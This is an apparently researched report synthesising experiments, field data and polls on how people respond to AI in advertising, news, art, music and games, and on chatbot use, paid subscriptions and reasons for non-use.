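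Other experiments suggest that disclosure does more damage when people expect sincerity. *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure in Cause-Related Marketing* (2025), which reports two Chinese experiments, found that disclosure lowered purchase intentions more when an advertisement tied the purchase to a good cause than when it only sold something. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, list earlier studies with similar results. In one, people became less loyal to brands that used AI to write emotional messages, but not to brands that used it for factual messages or for editing. Another found that AI-made advertisements hurt luxury brands by making them seem less authentic, unless the images looked highly creative. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026), in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, found that tourists also worried about authenticity, and that cues verifying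 the product reduced this worry. Hollenbeck, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, reports that disclosing AI can also lower trust in hotels and restaurants, where guests expect personal attention.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. This is a problem for regulators, because a disclosure rule would then reduce trust in the people who follow it. People who break the rule might still lose more trust if the public found out.

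In four studies, Le and colleagues found that people liked an advertisement more when they felt it clearly explained what AI had contributed, for example that it had generated the pictures. The benefit was larger when the label also signalled that the company was complying with regulations. The studies compared clearer labels with vaguer ones, so they don't show that a company would do better with a clear label than with none.

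AI labels do not always change how people respond. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that 95% of people believed a label attributing a policy message to AI, but the message persuaded them as much as it did people who saw no label. *Creative destruction* (2026) found that disclosing that AI had designed a game did not change what buyers would pay for it. In both cases people could judge the argument or the game for themselves, whereas a diner looking at a picture of a burger has to guess what the burger is like.

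### Hiding AI and overclaiming it

Companies can mislead customers about AI by claiming to use it when they don't, or by denying it when they do. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested both on 401 Americans. Participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said it did or didn't use AI. They then imagined falling ill, receiving less cover than they had hoped for, and learning whether the company had really used AI to calculate it. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

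| Company's claim | What it really did | Attitude to company | Likelihood of renewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that people punish hidden AI use but tolerate exaggeration. They find a large gap of 1.27 points between the company that hid its AI and the one that truthfully denied using any, but almost no gap between the company that exaggerated and the one that truthfully claimed to use AI.

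Their conclusion depends on which companies they compare. The company that hid its AI both lied and let AI calculate the cover, while the company that truthfully denied using AI did neither. The company that used AI and admitted it scored 0.90 points below the truthful denier. Hiding the AI lowered the score by only another 0.37 points, barely more than chance could produce, and hardly changed the likelihood of renewing. Exaggeration doesn't look harmless, because the company that exaggerated scored 0.95 points below the truthful denier, although neither had used AI.

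The simplest reading of the table is that people disliked any association between AI and their disappointing payout, and that lying about it mattered less. Health insurance is an extreme case because insurers' use of algorithms to refuse claims has caused public anger in the United States. The same penalties may not apply to other products, such as shampoo.

### What people click on

Click records from advertising platforms offer evidence about real behaviour. In one widely quoted comparison, AI-made advertisements had a click rate of 0.76% and human-made ones 0.65%. The figures come from *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), which used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. The data date from the summer of 2023, when Taboola launched a free tool for making advertisements with AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the figures in 2026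 from a Taboola publication.

The two rates imply that AI images attract about 17% more clicks, but they are raw totals that mix different advertisers, products and days. Exner and colleagues therefore compared "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI images and some without. There were 1,186 sets of siblings, containing 4,633 advertisements. Within these sets, AI images received about 4% fewer clicks after adjustment for other features of the advertisement, with a margin of error from 13% fewer to 6% more. The 17% advantage disappears, presumably because advertisers used more AI images in campaigns that were drawing more clicks anyway.

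Taboola did not tell readers which advertisements used AI, so the results don't measure the effect of a label. Exner and colleagues therefore asked five people to judge whether each image looked AI-made. The judges failed to identify 59% of the AI images and mistook a quarter of the human-made ones for AI. AI images that didn't look AI-made had a click rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.62% for those that did. Human-made images that looked AI-made were also clicked less often than other human-made images, at 0.55% against 0.67%.

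Readers seem to have penalised images that looked AI-generated, whether or not AI was involved. However, judges associated strong colours and displayed text with AI, and such images might attract fewer clicks because readers find them ugly. The pattern survived adjustments for colour, sharpness and other features, but the "AI look" was not assigned at random. Image generators have also improved greatly since 2023, which probably makes AI images harder to spot.

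Two later field tests favoured AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which AI images had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. The researchers used software that searched for high-performing AI images, so part of the gain may come from testing many candidates. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports a test by researchers at New York University and Emory University in which advertisements made entirely by AI received up to 19% more clicks than experts' work. Advertisements that experts had made and AI had altered did no better than the originals.

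The NYU and Emory researchers also tested disclosure. Labelled AI advertisements got 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ones on Google's network of partner sites, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If clicks on unlabelled human advertisements are set at 100, unlabelled AI advertisements get up to 119 and labelled ones about 68, so the label could have reduced clicks by as much as two-fifths. This is much larger than the effects on purchase intentions in most experiments, though a click is a small decision that a slight doubt can prevent. Google's software also chooses who sees each advertisement, so readers' reactions may not explain the whole effect.

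AI advertisements can also do badly for reasons other than aversion to AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, found that AI-written titles for Google advertisements received fewer views and clicks than human-written ones. The researchers suspect that the AI left out words that shoppers search for.

### Why the polls look so much worse

Polls about AI in marketing are far more negative than most of these experiments. In a survey by WordPress VIP, which runs websites for large companies, 60% of Americans said AI in a brand's messaging was "a turnoff, not a feature". Tom's Guide's *Companies are adding AI to their marketing* took this as support for people who doubt AI. Marketing Brew reported a global Harris Poll survey in which 63% of consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that used AI-generated advertisements.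 Gartner (2026), a business advice firm, found that 50% of 1,539 American consumers would prefer brands that avoid generative AI in their messages and advertising.

The 60% and −0.21 figures are compatible because polls measure the share of people who lean away from AI, while experiments measure the average size of the effect. If an AI label made every shopper a fifth of a standard deviation less keen, 100% would be put off but the average effect would still be small.

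The questions also have respondents consider AI in brand messaging on its own, while shoppers look at the price, the picture and the reviews as well. The choice between "a turnoff" and "a feature" leaves out a middle answer. The phrase "AI in a brand's messaging" is also vague, and a respondent who imagines a fake actor will answer differently from one who imagines a tidied-up background. Gallup found that Americans seem willing to accept AI as a creative tool for advertisers, but that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents object to AI-made people and voices.

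Most importantly, people can only act on their objections to AI when they notice it has been used. In the same Harris Poll survey, 73% said they would be less likely to trust an advertisement they *suspected* was AI-made, but the people who judged Taboola's images failed to spot most of the AI ones. When advertisements are labelled, people's behaviour is closer to what they tell pollsters, as the 31.5% drop in clicks shows. Polls may therefore predict behaviour better as labels spread. According to Le and colleagues, about 67% of people in a YouGov survey wanted brands to disclose AI-generated product images, and the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for some AI content.

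## Experiments and surveys on AI-made news, music, images and games

People object to AI-made news, music and pictures more in surveys than when researchers show or play them the works. In most tests they are poor at telling AI work from human work, and when they don't know who made it, they often like the AI version just as much. Labelling a work as AI-made usually lowers its ratings a little, as it does for products, but the label made no measurable difference in an experiment where people paid real money for computer games.

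### What people tell pollsters

News is one of the fields where people most want humans in charge. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people on opt-in panels in each of six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with AI news that had some human oversight, 43% with human-led news that used some AI, and 62% with news made entirely by people. Some of the discomfort is with news in general, since more than a third were not comfortable even with news made entirely by people. More than half were comfortable with AI correcting spelling or translating, but only 19% with artificial presenters or authors.

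The French streaming service Deezer commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries about AI music. Deezer (2025) reported that 80% wanted clear labels on songs made entirely by AI and 51% expected AI to fill streaming platforms with more low-quality, generic music. Among people who stream music, 40% said they would skip an AI song without listening to it and 66% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6% gave both answers.

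Deezer promotes itself as the only platform that tags AI songs, so it gains from a finding that listeners want tags. Its streaming figures reflect its own policy as well as its listeners' taste. AI songs made up 34% of daily uploads but only about 0.5% of streams, partly because Deezer removes them from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. It also judges that up to 70% of the streams they do get are fraudulent.

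People notice AI most on social media. In Verasight's 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes*, 20% said they "always" see it there. Many have grown suspicious as a result. In a YouGov survey covered in Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?*, Americans who were unsure about something online were six times as likely to assume it was fake as real.

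### "Slop" as a complaint

In 2025, "slop" became an established word for AI content that people disliked. The American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" (The New Daily, 2025). The American Dialect Society also picked "slop", in a vote at a meeting of more than 300 people. According to *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026), "AI slop" had been a nominee a year earlier, but by 2025 people understood the word without "AI" in front of it.

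The word "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines the new sense as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity by AI. The complaint is about quality and volume as well as AI, so a person can make it and still admire a good AI picture. Merriam-Webster also noted that people "found it annoying, and people ate it up", and considered the word more mocking than fearful. Dictionary editors and linguists chose the words of the year, so the awards show that the complaint was widely known, but not how many people shared it.

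### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested two possible advantages of human creators over AI. People might have better taste and so design better products, and buyers might pay extra for something because a human made it. They ran three linked studies with 1,025 Americans, who made or bought more than 1,600 computer games.

In July 2026, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game resembling Tetris or Pong and improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI agent that wrote the code. They could play each version before asking for changes. For comparison, a language model designed games on its own by sending the same coding agent one message with its idea for improving the same basic game. The model could not test or revise the result, which put it at a disadvantage.

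The designers then became buyers. Each stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. The computer then drew a random price. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and played the new game. Otherwise, the buyer paid nothing and played the basic one. The stated maximum affected whether the sale happened but not the price, so buyers had no reason to misstate it. Designers received the buyer's stated maximum as a bonus, so they had a reason to make games that people wanted.

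Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateur designers'. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and sold their games to 549 new buyers alongside the AI's games and some of the amateurs'. The professionals did better than the amateurs, but the new buyers still offered less for their games than for the AI's, and rated the AI's games more fun, creative and polished. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less.

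Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers cared who had designed a game by telling only a randomly chosen group of them. Across all the studies, AI games fetched 6.8 cents more than human ones among buyers who weren't told, and 6.0 cents more among those who were. Buyers who weren't told could not distinguish the two, putting the chance that a human had designed a game at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones.

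The experiment is good evidence that buyers still preferred the AI's games after learning that an AI had designed them, but weaker evidence that the label had no effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six cents either way on the 0.8-cent difference, so the label could have removed most of the AI games' advantage without the researchers detecting it. A loss of that size would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found in their meta-analysis.

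The market was also unusual. Buyers played each game for about a minute and risked less than a dollar. More than 80% of the July participants used AI tools, so people who avoid AI were probably scarce. Most importantly, an AI agent had written the code for every "human" game, and the label told buyers so. Buyers could choose between games made by a person working with AI and games made by AI alone, but no game was made without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt how far the results extend to music and books, where buyers often know and follow the person who made the work.

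### Labelled news and political messages

AI labels seem to make people trust news a little less without changing their views on its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults from a probability sample an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page resembling the BBC News website. For half the readers, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

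Readers who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but they were no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general. This sample gives better evidence about the British public than most experiments on labels, which rely on opt-in panels. But the experiment tested only one article on one subject, and some of the effect may come from people's opinion of ChatGPT in particular.

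Wang and colleagues also had half of the sample first read a short passage explaining generative AI and how news organisations use it. They expected the passage to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. On a rough calculation from their results, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the passage and 0.08 among those who had. Much of the drop may therefore have come from unfamiliarity. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

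*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect.

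Unlike the British readers, these Americans did not rate the text less accurate when they knew AI had written it. The wording of the label may explain the difference, since "an expert AI model" is more flattering than "ChatGPT". The researchers also chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, so the results may not apply to abortion or immigration. Older people, though, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Older Americans were still clearly more worried about AI than younger ones in that summer's polls, and a repeat in 2026 might find a different pattern.

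### When people prefer human art, poetry and music

The clearest preference for human work appears when researchers show people the same picture labelled as either human or AI work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these experiments. People who believed that AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable. The effect was larger among those who think only humans can be creative, and it appeared even when participants said they could not tell AI work from human work. Experiments with music have found similar effects.

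When works are unlabelled, people tend to guess that the ones they like were made by humans. Chen and colleagues studied a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures and then named a favourite. People judged their favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The pattern was equally strong for AI and human pictures.

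This held even for people who said they disliked AI art. The table shows three of the five groups, which were based on people's opinions of AI art. The last column gives the share of everyone in each group whose favourite was an AI picture they thought a human had made.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of these, thought it human-made | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most negative | 47% | 80% | 37% |
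| Neutral | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| Most positive | 60% | 56% | 34% |

Of the 50 pictures, 26 were AI-made, so 52% of favourites would have been AI-made if people had chosen at random. The people most hostile to AI art therefore avoided it only slightly, and when they did choose an AI-made picture, they mostly did not know it.

The participants were self-selected blog readers, so the percentages don't describe the public. The test also can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they enjoy it. Participants named a favourite only after judging all the pictures, and may have picked from the ones they had judged to be human-made.

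In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written each one. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five were by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI poems higher, but the more they liked a poem, the more likely they were to credit a human. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance that they would do so by 11.5 percentage points. Porter and Machery suggest that readers treat their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author. Chen and colleagues found the same reasoning in some of the explanations people wrote.

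In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 152 people listened to four instrumental clips, some meant to be calming and others upbeat. They tended to find the human-composed clips better at producing the intended emotion, but leaned towards preferring the AI clips.

### Can people tell the difference?

People are usually only a little better than chance at spotting AI-made work, but the result depends on the material. The typical person in the blog's picture test got 60% right. Its organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults, such as garbled text or malformed hands, so the remaining ones were harder to spot than average.

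In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) gave listeners pairs of songs and asked which was AI-made. Each pair had one song that an ordinary user had made with the AI music service Suno and one human song recorded before Suno existed. After excluding people who failed a check or already knew a song, they had 308 listeners, many of them volunteers reached through a Brazilian university. Among listeners who named one song of the pair, 53% were right when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than chance. This rose to 66% when the two songs sounded alike, and to 75% when the similar songs had lyrics. Similar songs may make oddities in an AI voice easier to hear. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than beginners.

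These rates leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-made, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Each pair contained exactly one AI-made song, so none of those answers was correct. When they are included, listeners identified the AI song about a third of the time.

Deezer's much-quoted result, that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, is less informative. Its survey played three rock clips, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy (TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music*, 2025). Deezer does not explain what counted as failing. If people had to get all three right, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, and someone who was right about 60% of songs would fail 78% of the time. A 97% failure rate is worse than guessing,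 which suggests that at least one clip misled nearly everybody, so the result may depend heavily on those three clips.

### Why surveys and tests disagree

Part of the explanation is that people in surveys and experiments are judging different things. A survey asks about AI music or AI art as a category, and respondents probably think of the examples they have noticed, which tend to be the bad ones. Researchers choose works that are good enough to test, which excludes most of what people call slop. Someone can therefore complain about slop and still name an AI picture as a favourite without contradiction. The blog's picture test is the best evidence for this explanation because it recorded the same people's opinions of AI art and their choices.

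The quantity of AI content matters too, and experiments hardly measure it. A buyer in the games market saw at most four games, all of which worked, while Deezer receives about 50,000 AI songs a day. Even if every song were tolerable, people would have to search harder for what they wanted and would doubt more of what they found, including work by humans. To test this, researchers would have to give people feeds with different amounts of AI content for weeks and track what they did.

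People also mind AI more when the work has more serious consequences. Pew Research Center asked Americans how they would react to learning that AI had made something they liked. According to the chart site Voronoi, 38% would like a piece of music less, while 71% would like a political candidate less if AI had written the speech. The British experiment fits this pattern, since readers doubted the accuracy of a labelled article, and accuracy matters for news but hardly at all for a game. The persuasion experiment fits less well, because its messages concerned public policy and the label made no difference.

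Concern for artists is another possible reason. In Deezer's survey, 70% thought AI music threatened musicians' livelihoods, and 73% thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted music without the artists' clear approval. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a narrow version of this concern by telling some buyers that their payment would go to the human designer and others that it would not. This made no difference to what buyers would pay. But whether a stranger receives a few cents is a poor measure of loyalty to a favourite musician. People can also worry about how law and policy treat artists without changing what they listen to.

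Finally, people dislike feeling deceived. In Deezer's survey, 52% were uncomfortable about being unable to tell AI music from human music. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, most thought it important to be able to tell who had made pictures, videos and text. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* gives the figures as 76% who called it extremely or very important and 12% who felt confident they could do it. (Its headline turns this into a demand for labels, which is a slightly different question.)

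In the games market, the buyers who learned the designer's identity did so before making an offer, so they had no reason to feel tricked. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment closer to everyday life, in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it and gave it lower ratings after learning that it was AI. In the blog's test, more than a third of the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, so they would be in the same position if someone told them who had made it.

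## What people use, pay for and switch off

About half of American adults use chatbots, and the number of people worldwide who pay for one is growing fast. Frequent users are much more hopeful about AI than people who avoid it, but most Americans who expect it to harm society have tried it. Many of them seem to find AI useful for their own tasks while expecting it to damage things beyond their control, such as jobs and privacy.

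### Counting the users

In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, and 24% said they used them daily. In 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question, 33% said they used chatbots. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 44% of adults, up from 18% in 2023. People mostly used chatbots for practical purposes. Among all adults, 42% used them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, while 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% used them for work.

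About 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity, and about 10% said they hurt it. Only users answered the question, so these figures equal 30% and 5% of all adults. Opinion was more divided on creativity, with 21% of all adults saying chatbots helped and 11% saying they hurt. Nearly three-quarters of users said chatbots made no difference to their happiness.

Estimates of how many people "use AI" depend heavily on the question. The surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people had used *or interacted with* AI in the past month, which can include AI they never asked for. NORC, a research organisation that also uses a random panel, asked about AI in personal life for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In March 2026 YouGov asked its opt-in panel whether they had ever used AI tools.

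| Survey | Dates | Any use (%) | Daily or regular use (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NORC | November 2025 | 62 | 21 |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 49 | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 84 | 22 |
| YouGov | March 2026 | 65 | 22 |

The four pollsters' estimates of how many people use AI at all differ by as much as 35 percentage points, but all four find that a little over a fifth of adults use it often.

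AI use had fallen when Annenberg repeated its survey in June and July 2026. The share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month had risen from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day had fallen from 22% to 16%. Changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance, especially as most respondents were the same people. Students' summer holidays may explain part of the fall, since near-daily use dropped from 25% to 14% among under-30s. But it also dropped from 17% to 11% among over-65s, few of whom are students.

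The companies' own counts of their users worldwide have only gone up. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026) and 1.2 billion by late September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). It reached a billion about seven months after OpenAI's internal target, but the target was so ambitious that missing it is not evidence of a backlash. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed a billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two totals are not comparable, because Google counts people who use the app at least once a month and OpenAI counts those who use ChatGPT at least once a week.

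### Who pays

Paying for a chatbot is better evidence of wanting it than using a free one. In October 2025, a Deutsche Bank analysis of payments in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain suggested that ChatGPT was struggling to attract new subscribers there (Fortune, 2025).

That finding is now out of date, at least for the world as a whole, because subscriptions have grown since then. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026. That is roughly double the February figure of 50 million, but Faisal notes that the earlier figure covered only consumers, while the new one includes business plans. Goodwin reported on the trade site Search Engine Land that OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February. Including them brings the February total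 to 59 million, so subscriptions grew about 70% in nine months.

OpenAI has not said how its 100 million paying users divide between individuals and businesses, which matters because an employer's subscription shows what the employer wants. But even if the number of business users had tripled since February, about 73 million individuals would still be paying, up from 50 million. Over the same period, the share of weekly users who pay rose from about one in 15 to one in 12, so most still use ChatGPT without paying.

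The newest products are personal agents, programs that act on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an assistant that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals unprompted. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about 3% of adults there. Regular use was lower, with just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data from a few weeks after the launch reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

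OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to Plus subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought and, with the owner's approval, starts a refund request. An agent like this needs much more access to someone's accounts than a chatbot does. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure. The number of people who grant that access will be a good test of how much this worry affects behaviour.

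### Built-in AI, and turning it off

Many people use AI because a company added it to something they already used. In the February survey, 60% of adults told Pew they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot.

Google is making it harder to tell people who choose to use AI from people who get it by default. AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary search are becoming one product. Once they have merged, Google's count of AI users will include nearly everyone who searches. The same problem affects workplaces, because OpenAI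 turned Dots on by default for large employers that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise.

Sales of phones and computers are poor evidence about demand for AI because buyers usually can't choose the same device without its AI features. A company could learn what the features are worth by selling the same phone with and without them and seeing how much extra people paid. Pew found that 35% of adults had a smart speaker at home, 18% had a doorbell with AI features and 13% had a robot vacuum with AI features, but someone may buy such a doorbell for its camera rather than its AI.

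The clearest figure on opting out still comes from Firefox, where about 1% of users turned off all the AI features. Most Firefox users chose a browser that did not come with their device, so they are probably more willing than most people to change a setting. The share might therefore be even lower in Chrome or Windows.

Settings show only one way of avoiding AI, though, and the most common way is never to open a chatbot.

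### Why half of adults don't use chatbots

Non-users are mostly older people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, who analysed the same February survey, found that 77% of over-65s and 58% of people aged 50 to 64 never used one, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 34% of under-30s. Weighted by the size of each age group, about six in ten non-users are over 50. The researchers asked non-users about five possible reasons:

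| Reason | Major reason (%) | Major or minor reason (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60 | 83 |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54 | 79 |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45 | 76 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 55 |
| Think others would judge them | 3 | 14 |

Lack of interest was the most common reason for not using chatbots, but most non-users also gave reasons that companies or teachers could in principle address. Gottfried and colleagues did not include moral objections in their list of reasons, though these were among the main reasons non-users gave in Gallup's workplace survey. Someone who refuses to use chatbots because of what they might do to artists or jobs could only have answered that they weren't interested.

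Few non-users plan to start using chatbots. Two-thirds said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, including 40% (a fifth of all adults) who said they were not at all likely to. Another 16% were somewhat likely and 5% very or extremely likely. If everyone in those last two groups started and no current user stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults. Some of those who said they were not at all likely to start will do so anyway, because people are not good at predicting what they will use, and others will use AI without a chatbot as companies build it into more products.

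### Users and non-users compared

People who use AI more expect better things from it. In March 2026 YouGov asked what effect AI would have on society:

| Experience of AI | Share of adults (%) | Expect positive effects (%) | Expect negative effects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use it regularly | 22 | 39 | 26 |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43 | 14 | 51 |
| Have seen others use it, but never used it | 17 | 4 | 62 |
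| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14 | 2 | 60 |

Trying AI a few times goes with only slightly better expectations, and even among regular users fewer than half are optimistic.

NORC found a similar pattern for trust. In November 2025, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity "appears to build confidence", but a single survey can't show that. Optimists may be more willing to try AI and keep using it. Another factor, such as education, could also increase both use and trust. Graduates trusted AI more, and 78% of them used it in their personal lives, compared with 50% of people with no education beyond high school.

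National trends don't show whether using AI improves people's opinions of it either. NORC reported that opinion about AI's effect on society was stable in 2025, when use grew quickly. But it asked that question only in August and November, and most of the growth came between April and August. Even if using AI did improve opinions, the effect would be hard to detect in national polls. In YouGov's poll, the share expecting negative effects was about 18 points lower among people who had used AI than among those who hadn't. If the whole gap came from using AI, a 16-point rise in use would lower the national figure by only three points, and one month of bad news could hide that.

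A better method is to follow the same people and compare those who started using AI with similar people who didn't. Annenberg has the data to do this, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Its report gives the average change in their answers, but doesn't compare the people who took up AI with those who gave it up. Individual answers changed considerably between the surveys, with a correlation of 0.66 for how often people used AI and 0.64 for the effect they expected it to have on the country.

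Between the two surveys, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Users may have become more optimistic about AI and non-users more pessimistic, but the groups did not contain the same people each time. If pessimists stopped using AI between the surveys, the remaining users would look more optimistic, and non-users could look more pessimistic, without anyone changing their mind. This is unlikely to explain all of the change, because about four in five of the people who stopped would have to have been pessimists already. Each of the three changes is also small enough to be chance.

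Makridis used Gallup's panel, which follows the same workers over time, and found more fear of job loss among frequent AI users. Familiarity with AI therefore does not ease every worry about it.

### Why use rises while opinion worsens

One explanation is that people have no easy way to avoid AI. This fits search summaries and office software, and probably helps explain why 84% of adults told Annenberg they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. It doesn't explain the growth of ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out, or why tens of millions of people pay for it.

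Pressure from employers and schools is another possibility. NORC found that the share of adults who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025, but the share who never used it in their personal lives fell just as much, from 51% to 38%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that people on individual plans, which exclude employers' subscriptions, used ChatGPT more often and for more tasks over time. Some of them may have been doing homework or office work on their own accounts, so these figures don't rule out pressure, but they make it unlikely to be the main cause.

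Differences between users and non-users only partly explain why so many people use AI while so many worry about it. Regular users are the most positive group, and people who have never used AI are the most negative. But in YouGov's poll, 47% of adults expected AI to have negative effects on society, and people who had used AI made up about 28 of those 47 points. The explanation fits young adults even less well. In February, 66% of under-30s used chatbots, and in June, 55% of under-30s told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. Unless this group changed a great deal in four months, at least a fifth of them must both use chatbots and worry about AI.

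The data best fit the idea that people benefit from AI privately but expect it to harm the public. If so, users and non-users should disagree about effects that people can judge from their own use, and agree about harms that one person's use hardly affects. Annenberg found roughly this in June and July. The table shows the percentage of each group that expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

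| Impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about education, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. More non-users than users were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, non-users were five to seven points more pessimistic about jobs and privacy, a much smaller gap than the 33 points on the country as a whole.

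Private benefit explains why someone can use AI every day and still worry about it, but not why worry has grown. People presumably also found chatbots useful in 2024, when under-30s were much less worried than they are now. Either under-30s have since changed their view of the public harms, or they have begun to doubt the private benefits too. The second possibility deserves more attention, because many under-30s already expect AI to affect them personally for the worse.

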